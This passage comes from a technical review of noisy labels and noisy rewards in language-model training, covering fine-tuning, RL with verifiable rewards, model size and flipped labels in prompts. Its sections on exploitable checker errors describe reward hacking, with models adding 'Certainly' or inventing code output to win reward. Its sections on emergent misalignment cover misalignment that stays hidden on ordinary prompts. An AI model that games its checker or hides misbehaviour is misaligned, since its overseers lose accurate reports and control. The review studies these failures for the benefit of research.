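Ordinary wrong-answer solutions did better because many contained mostly sound reasoning. The researchers inspected ten from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with correct answers, including one that counted the same combinations of school courses twice but reached the right total by luck. The final answer is therefore a noisy label for the reasoning. The final answer matters more in Countdown, where a solution needs an exact sequence of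 operations. Wrong-answer solutions were only about half as useful there, as measured by final accuracy.

### Filtering and rewriting responses

If a response can be partly right, rewriting it may preserve more information than dropping it. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, use the model they are about to fine-tune to do this:

1. The model answers each question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. If the two answers and the label agree, the example counts as clean.
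2. For every other question, the model answers once more with similar clean examples in its prompt. It then reviews this answer and the reasoned one, and writes a new label.
3. The method keeps the half of the new labels whose answers in step 2 had the lowest average loss per token, which means that the model was most confident in them.

The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with 30%, 50% and 70% noise. PubMedQA covers biomedical research, DROP tests reading and arithmetic, and FPB covers finance.

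| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

Standard fine-tuning on noisy data nearly always made the model worse. RobustFT prevented this damage, but it usually improved on the original model by only a few points. Simpler filtering didn't work. When the model selected its own training examples, it reached only 59.1%, 53.4% and 44.0% on MMLU, and training on its own direct answers gave 64.7%. RobustFT relies on the model's existing knowledge, so it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

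### How a checker's errors change the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its own solutions and an automatic checker scores them, for example by comparing the final answer with a reference or running tests on code. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

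A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right one that it rejects. Let FP be the share of wrong responses it accepts and FN the share of right responses it rejects. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and the model is right with probability c, then

expected reward = c(1 − FN) + (1 − c)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)c.

For a model that is right half the time, this gives:

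| Checker | Right response | Wrong response | Expected reward | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% false negatives | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20% false positives | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% of both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The gap, J = 1 − FP − FN, determines which way random errors push the model. When both error rates equal e, J is the factor 1 − 2e from the theory of preference flips. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers to MATH problems and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model used as a checker on the same benchmark had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its J was 0.50.

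Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the probability b of a wrong response changes during idealized GRPO training:

db/dt = −η(J/s)b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, b falls towards zero, however noisy the checker. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. Noise therefore affects the speed of learning but not its destination. The delay can be long, because b eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them. Cutting the error rate tenfold then takes about ten times as much training instead of three.

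### Random wrong rewards

Results from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on how much wrong rewards matter. Gupta and Joshi trace most of the disagreement to the kind of error, and random errors do the least harm. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. The model didn't learn when 50% were flipped, where J is zero. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

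In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), the researchers trained Qwen3 8B to write Python programs and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. Average scores stayed within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and at 20% noise the data are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points.

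Flipping the rewards of individual responses did more harm than flipping those of whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score was 86.4% with individual flips and 89.1% with group flips, compared with 90.0% with clean rewards. If all eight programs in a group are correct, flipping all their rewards leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Flipping only one makes a correct program look worse than the other seven, and the model learns to avoid it.

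When training is short, noise that slows learning can also lower the final score. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, models trained for two epochs scored 20.8% with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, they scored 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained without clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change the model, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. Their correction for estimated flip rates improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

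### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can't learn to cause a random false positive, but it can learn to write whatever a faulty checker accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers and built specific faults into the checker:

| Fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
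| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, until the model drops the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The two keywords differ because the model can put "Certainly" in front of an otherwise normal solution, but to use "python", it learned to write code and then invent the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

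The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. "python" caused a collapse even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. In another test, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse. A checker that accepted errors on both sides, and so made more mistakes, only stopped progress early. False negatives are usually safer because the model can get more reward by avoiding whatever triggers them.

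Models sometimes, but not always, learn to exploit the errors of existing checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as the judge in which 94% of responses became the opening phrase "Thought Process:". In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete tests for MBPP programs raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed and the model did not increasingly exploit the gaps in the tests.

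An engineer who sees the reward rising can't tell which of these cases is occurring. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect errors that the verifier accepts. An engineer therefore needs to audit some of the accepted responses throughout training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, occasionally using a perfect checker helped, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

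### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer makes the checker reject every right response to that question and accept wrong ones that match the reference. For that question, FN is 100% and J equals −FP. If the model never gives the reference answer, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes gives that answer, training reinforces the mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls the first case an inactive noisy label and the second an active one. Its method replaces a suspicious reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has stayed stable. This raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 3.6% to 3.9%.

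Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong references do more harm than an earlier study had suggested. In that study, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH problems rose by 24.1 points with wrong references and 29.1 points with correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were right. After they removed these, the model scored 9.0 points lower than with correct references and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

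The loss grew with the noise rate, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over several benchmarks. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) introduces similar errors by replacing references with the model's most common wrong answer, and reports little loss up to 30% in most settings. These findings are compatible, since a loss of a few points can be considered small or important. At higher rates, Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong references in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems. Llama fitted wrong references in mathematics almost as fast as correct ones, which suggests memorization.

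Human errors did comparable damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original. A correction method designed for random reward errors didn't reliably help, even in the mathematics experiments, where the researchers gave it the true noise rates. The method assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but these errors did.

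Shao and colleagues also report a gain of 21.4 points from rewards assigned at random, which contaminated references can't explain. They attribute the gain to clipping, which can amplify habits from pretraining even when the reward contains no information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points instead to test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gain and that the strength of the model matters more. The cause remains unsettled, but the gains often disappear in other model families, so they are weak evidence that wrong rewards are harmless.

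### Wrong answers that change behaviour elsewhere

Training on wrong answers in one narrow field can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it in GPT-4o after fine-tuning the model on code with security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in several fields, using 6,000 questions per field and responses that were either obviously or subtly wrong. Both kinds of response caused broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong ones caused slightly more.

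*Conditional misalignment* (2026) varied the share of wrong data by mixing insecure code with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Under a system prompt about coding, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often as the share of insecure code rose, averaged over several questions. But on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it appeared suddenly above a threshold. Mixing in good data can also hide misalignment, because a model may behave well on ordinary questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembles its training data.

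Other mixing experiments gave different results. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and the subject of the advice mattered far more. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that carefully selected safety data consistently reduced general misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, even when it added only 5% to the training set. The choice of good examples may explain the difference, so there is no single safe share of wrong data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the form of the prompts while keeping the content the same, for example from requests for advice to code, also strongly affected how much misalignment arose.

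A model that loses accuracy gets worse at the task it was trained on, whereas a model with emergent misalignment changes how it answers questions that the training data never covered. A test set from the training task therefore can't detect emergent misalignment, and the model's answers can remain fluent and coherent. Correcting the training answers is still the most direct remedy, but an engineer who can't check them all should also test the model on unrelated questions, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

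## Whether robustness grows with model size

An engineer who can't correct the training labels might hope that a larger model will cope better with the errors. The answer depends on what the engineer measures. Suppose a small and a large model learn the four news topics from labels that are 40% wrong:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean labels | 90% | 95% |
| Peak accuracy with noisy labels | 86% | 93% |
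| Final accuracy with noisy labels | 60% | 75% |
| Epoch at which it has memorized half the wrong labels | 8 | 3 |

The large model memorizes wrong labels sooner but loses less accuracy. By the end of training, noise has lowered the small model's accuracy by 30 points and the large model's by 20. The small model has already lost 4 of those points at its peak, and it loses the other 26 afterward. For the large model, these figures are 2 and 18 points.

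For someone who trains for one epoch, the accuracy lost by the end of that epoch matters most. If a model memorizes wrong labels quickly, even a slightly longer run could do harm, but the fall in accuracy after its peak is irrelevant if training stops before it begins. For someone who trains to convergence, memorization speed hardly matters, because both models end up fitting the wrong labels. The accuracy lost by the end of training measures the damage, and the fall after the peak shows how much of it early stopping would have prevented.

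### Speed of memorization

The best-known evidence on how quickly models memorize comes from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and counted how many times each model had to see its training text before it predicted 90% of the next tokens correctly. Larger models needed fewer passes, even at the same learning rate. They also generally predicted more of the training text correctly before they began to overfit, as shown by rising perplexity on held-out text.

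Like the tests of verbatim recall described above, this is weak evidence about wrong labels. Tirumala and colleagues counted every correct prediction on the training text as memorized, so a model can also score higher by learning more English.

Liu and Lu trained networks on addition modulo 113, with some wrong sums in the training data. The larger networks that generalized better also memorized the wrong sums faster, so faster memorization doesn't have to mean worse generalization.

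A model trained for one epoch sees each random error only once, which limits how much it can memorize, whatever its size. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they recur across many examples, although larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the weak-to-strong experiments.

### Final accuracy and network width

Final accuracy doesn't always rise steadily with size. Liu and Lu varied the hidden layer from 17 to 4,097 units and found a pattern called double descent. As the network grew, test error rose near the size at which the network could just fit all the labels, then fell again. Stronger weight decay moved this peak to larger sizes. The larger of two networks could therefore be better or worse, depending on where their sizes fall relative to the peak.

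With enough noise, the error can rise once more at even larger widths. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, call this the final ascent. They derived it for a linear network with a random first layer of p units, trained on n examples with d input features each. If the noise in the labels has variance σ², its contribution to the test error is proportional to

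κ = σ²d/n.

For one setting of the weight penalty (λ₀ = 0.05), their formula gives a contribution of 0.42κ when p is half of d, 0.71κ when they are equal, 0.91κ when p is twice d and 0.99κ when it is ten times d. Extra width also reduces the error from an overly simple model. When κ is small, this reduction outweighs the increase in the κ term, and the widest network is best. When κ is large, an intermediate width is best. Doubling the number of examples halves κ, so more data reduces the risk of using a large network.

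Xue and colleagues also saw the final ascent in ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR, in some cases with only 20% noise. Stronger weight penalties, ELR and DivideMix all made it more pronounced because they lowered the loss most at intermediate widths. An engineer who uses one of these methods therefore has reason to try a smaller model too. However, the final ascent is a rise in test loss, which can happen when a classifier becomes overconfident, even if its accuracy stays the same.

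### The fall after the peak

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found essentially no benefit from early stopping in their large image networks, but they used an unusual kind of noise. Their main training set contained 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and 1,400 photographs of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They trained networks with about 1, 10 or 100 weights per image for 1,500 epochs and tested them on new photographs of cats and dogs.

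In shallow networks, test error fell and then rose as the networks fitted the cars' labels. In the larger, deeper networks, it was lowest after they had fitted all of those labels, and it rose little afterwards. The result held with other loss functions, optimizers and batch sizes, and with up to 80% of the training images randomly labelled.

The heavy noise was all on cars, though, and the test set contained no cars. A network may be able to memorize the cars' labels without changing how it classifies cats and dogs. When the researchers put the random labels on cats and dogs instead, early stopping still offered little benefit for most of the large networks, but some had a visible gap between their best and final error. Only about 10% of the labels were wrong this time, because 20% of the images had random labels and about half of those were right by chance.

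Results have differed when the tested classes had heavier noise. At 60% noise, the ResNet-18 that Szczeinca and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 declined sharply after its peak. BERT has about 110 million weights, or roughly 1,000 per AG News training article, while the largest networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová had about 2.7 million weights and no pretraining. Even so, BERT lost more than 40 points on AG News at 70% noise. A model with many weights per example can still need early stopping.

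Existing theory for shallow networks predicts that fitting random labels eventually harms accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied when it doesn't, using kernel methods, which predict a new example's label from its similarity to the training examples. In their setting, the similarity has a linear part, of strength μ₁, which the method uses to learn the rule that the examples share. The remaining part, of strength μ⋆, connects each training example almost only to itself, so the method can use it to store a random label with little effect on other predictions.

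If a share ε of the labels is random, the boundary in their phase diagram lies at

μ₁/μ⋆ = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

| Ratio μ₁/μ⋆ | Effect of training until every label fits |
|---|---|
| Above the boundary | Test error eventually rises, so early stopping helps |
| Below the boundary | Test error keeps falling, but ends above the best possible value |
| On the boundary | Test error ends at the lowest value that any of these kernels reaches at any time |

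The boundary is 0.83 when 20% of the labels are random and 0.44 when 50% are. A kernel with a ratio of 0.7 therefore doesn't need early stopping at 20% but does at 50%. This proves that fitting every random label can be the best choice. It doesn't explain why large networks would behave this way, because a kernel's features are fixed and the diagram has no axis for depth or size.

### Language models of one family

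Comparisons within one model family avoid some of the differences in architecture and pretraining data. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned models with 270 million to 4 billion weights from six families, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training answers with bad ones of two kinds:

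- Irrelevant answers came from other, randomly chosen questions.
- Counterfactual answers had the right form but contradicted the question's content. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them.

When a quarter of the training answers were irrelevant, the models still averaged about 80% accuracy on new questions, and accuracy fell to zero only when all the training answers were irrelevant. Models adopted counterfactual answers much more readily, and the larger models in the Gemma and Qwen families did so most consistently. This fits the difference between random and patterned errors, since a model can learn the rule "contradict the question" and apply it to new questions, and a more capable model may learn it better.

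Scaria and colleagues also report that the best models lost the most accuracy, but those models started with the highest accuracy. Before this training, the Gemma model with 4 billion weights answered 94% of the test questions correctly, and the one with 270 million answered 42%. If both fell to 25%, roughly the average accuracy after training on many counterfactual answers, the larger model would lose 69 points and the smaller one 17, but both would end equally accurate. The models' adoption of the counterfactual rule is therefore better evidence about robustness than the size of the drop.

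Model size has had no reliable effect on robustness to noisy rewards. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results for 40% of groups, Qwen3 4B reached a best score of 80.4% and Qwen3 8B reached 76.9%. With more random seeds, the 8B model averaged about 81.7%, putting it ahead of the 4B model. The researchers conclude that neither size is clearly more robust.

Larger models may also be more likely to fail outright. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserted random tokens into pretraining text and counted how often the loss diverged, meaning that training became unstable. At the same noise rate, larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers. With only 5% noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs. Similar instability might explain why one of the Llama-2 runs on flipped sentiment labels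 collapsed to 27.2%, although random tokens are a different kind of noise from wrong labels.

### Flipped labels in a prompt

Wrong labels can also mislead a model without training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, the researchers put 16 labelled examples per class into a prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels. Small models mostly kept giving the true answers, while large ones followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped.

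By that measure, the large models were less robust. But labels that are all flipped consistently define a new task, and a model that follows them has learned that task. An ideal learner in a two-class task would stay accurate until half the labels were wrong, then switch to predicting the flipped labels. Following a prompt with 100% flipped labels is therefore not evidence that a model will fail when 30% are flipped. The large models also learned better when neutral words replaced the usual class names, which supports the view that they were learning from the examples.

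More recent open models follow the 2023 pattern less closely. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks. The table shows accuracy for three sizes of Gemma 3, first after eight correctly labelled examples and then after eight wrongly labelled ones. The MRPC task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

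| Task | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.2 / 66.9 | 90.7 / 81.6 | 93.1 / 63.0 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 83.2 / 59.2 | 92.2 / 81.1 | 95.0 / 57.4 |
| AG News (topics) | 77.7 / 68.4 | 85.0 / 66.2 | 86.7 / 46.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 65.7 / 49.5 | 72.5 / 59.3 | 78.0 / 72.2 |

The 12B model lost the most accuracy on six of the eight tasks, which fits the earlier trend. But on both sentiment tasks the 4B model lost less than the 1B model, and on MRPC the largest model lost the least. Krishna Kumar concludes that none of the models could override the usual meaning of the labels, and reports an override rate of zero. That rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no prediction can do, so it would be zero for any model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 37.4% accuracy on SST-2, so its predictions matched the flipped labels more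 often than the true ones.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels from a prompt in tasks that depend on understanding the given text.

Training can matter as much as size. With every label flipped, the original PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), symbol tuning, which uses neutral class names, reversed this effect, and models of every size followed flipped labels much better. The researchers treat this as a restored ability, though it could be a drawback for someone whose prompt contains mislabelled examples.

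### What distorts comparisons between sizes

Many comparisons between models of different sizes also change other factors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* used LoRA for Qwen2 and Llama-2 but not for the smaller GPT-2 in its main comparison, which could make the larger models look more robust. The method made little difference when the researchers also trained GPT-2 with LoRA. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning.

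The amount of training also differed. For translation, GPT-2 trained for 30 epochs, Llama-2 for 10 and Qwen2 for 3. At 40% noise, GPT-2 lost almost two thirds of its translation score and the others lost less than 5%, but GPT-2 also saw each wrong translation three to ten times as often, which gave it more opportunity to memorize the errors. Training for the same number of epochs doesn't make the comparison fair if batch sizes differ. For sentiment, all three models trained for three epochs, but Llama-2 received about 1,900 weight updates, GPT-2 about 940 and Qwen2 375.

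Prior knowledge is harder to account for. If the larger model already knows the benchmark better, a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that it can learn a new task from noisy labels. Measuring accuracy before fine-tuning helps, but it can underestimate what a model knows if the model gives correct answers in the wrong format, as GPT-2 and Llama-2 probably did on sentiment. A prompt with a few correct examples gives a better estimate.
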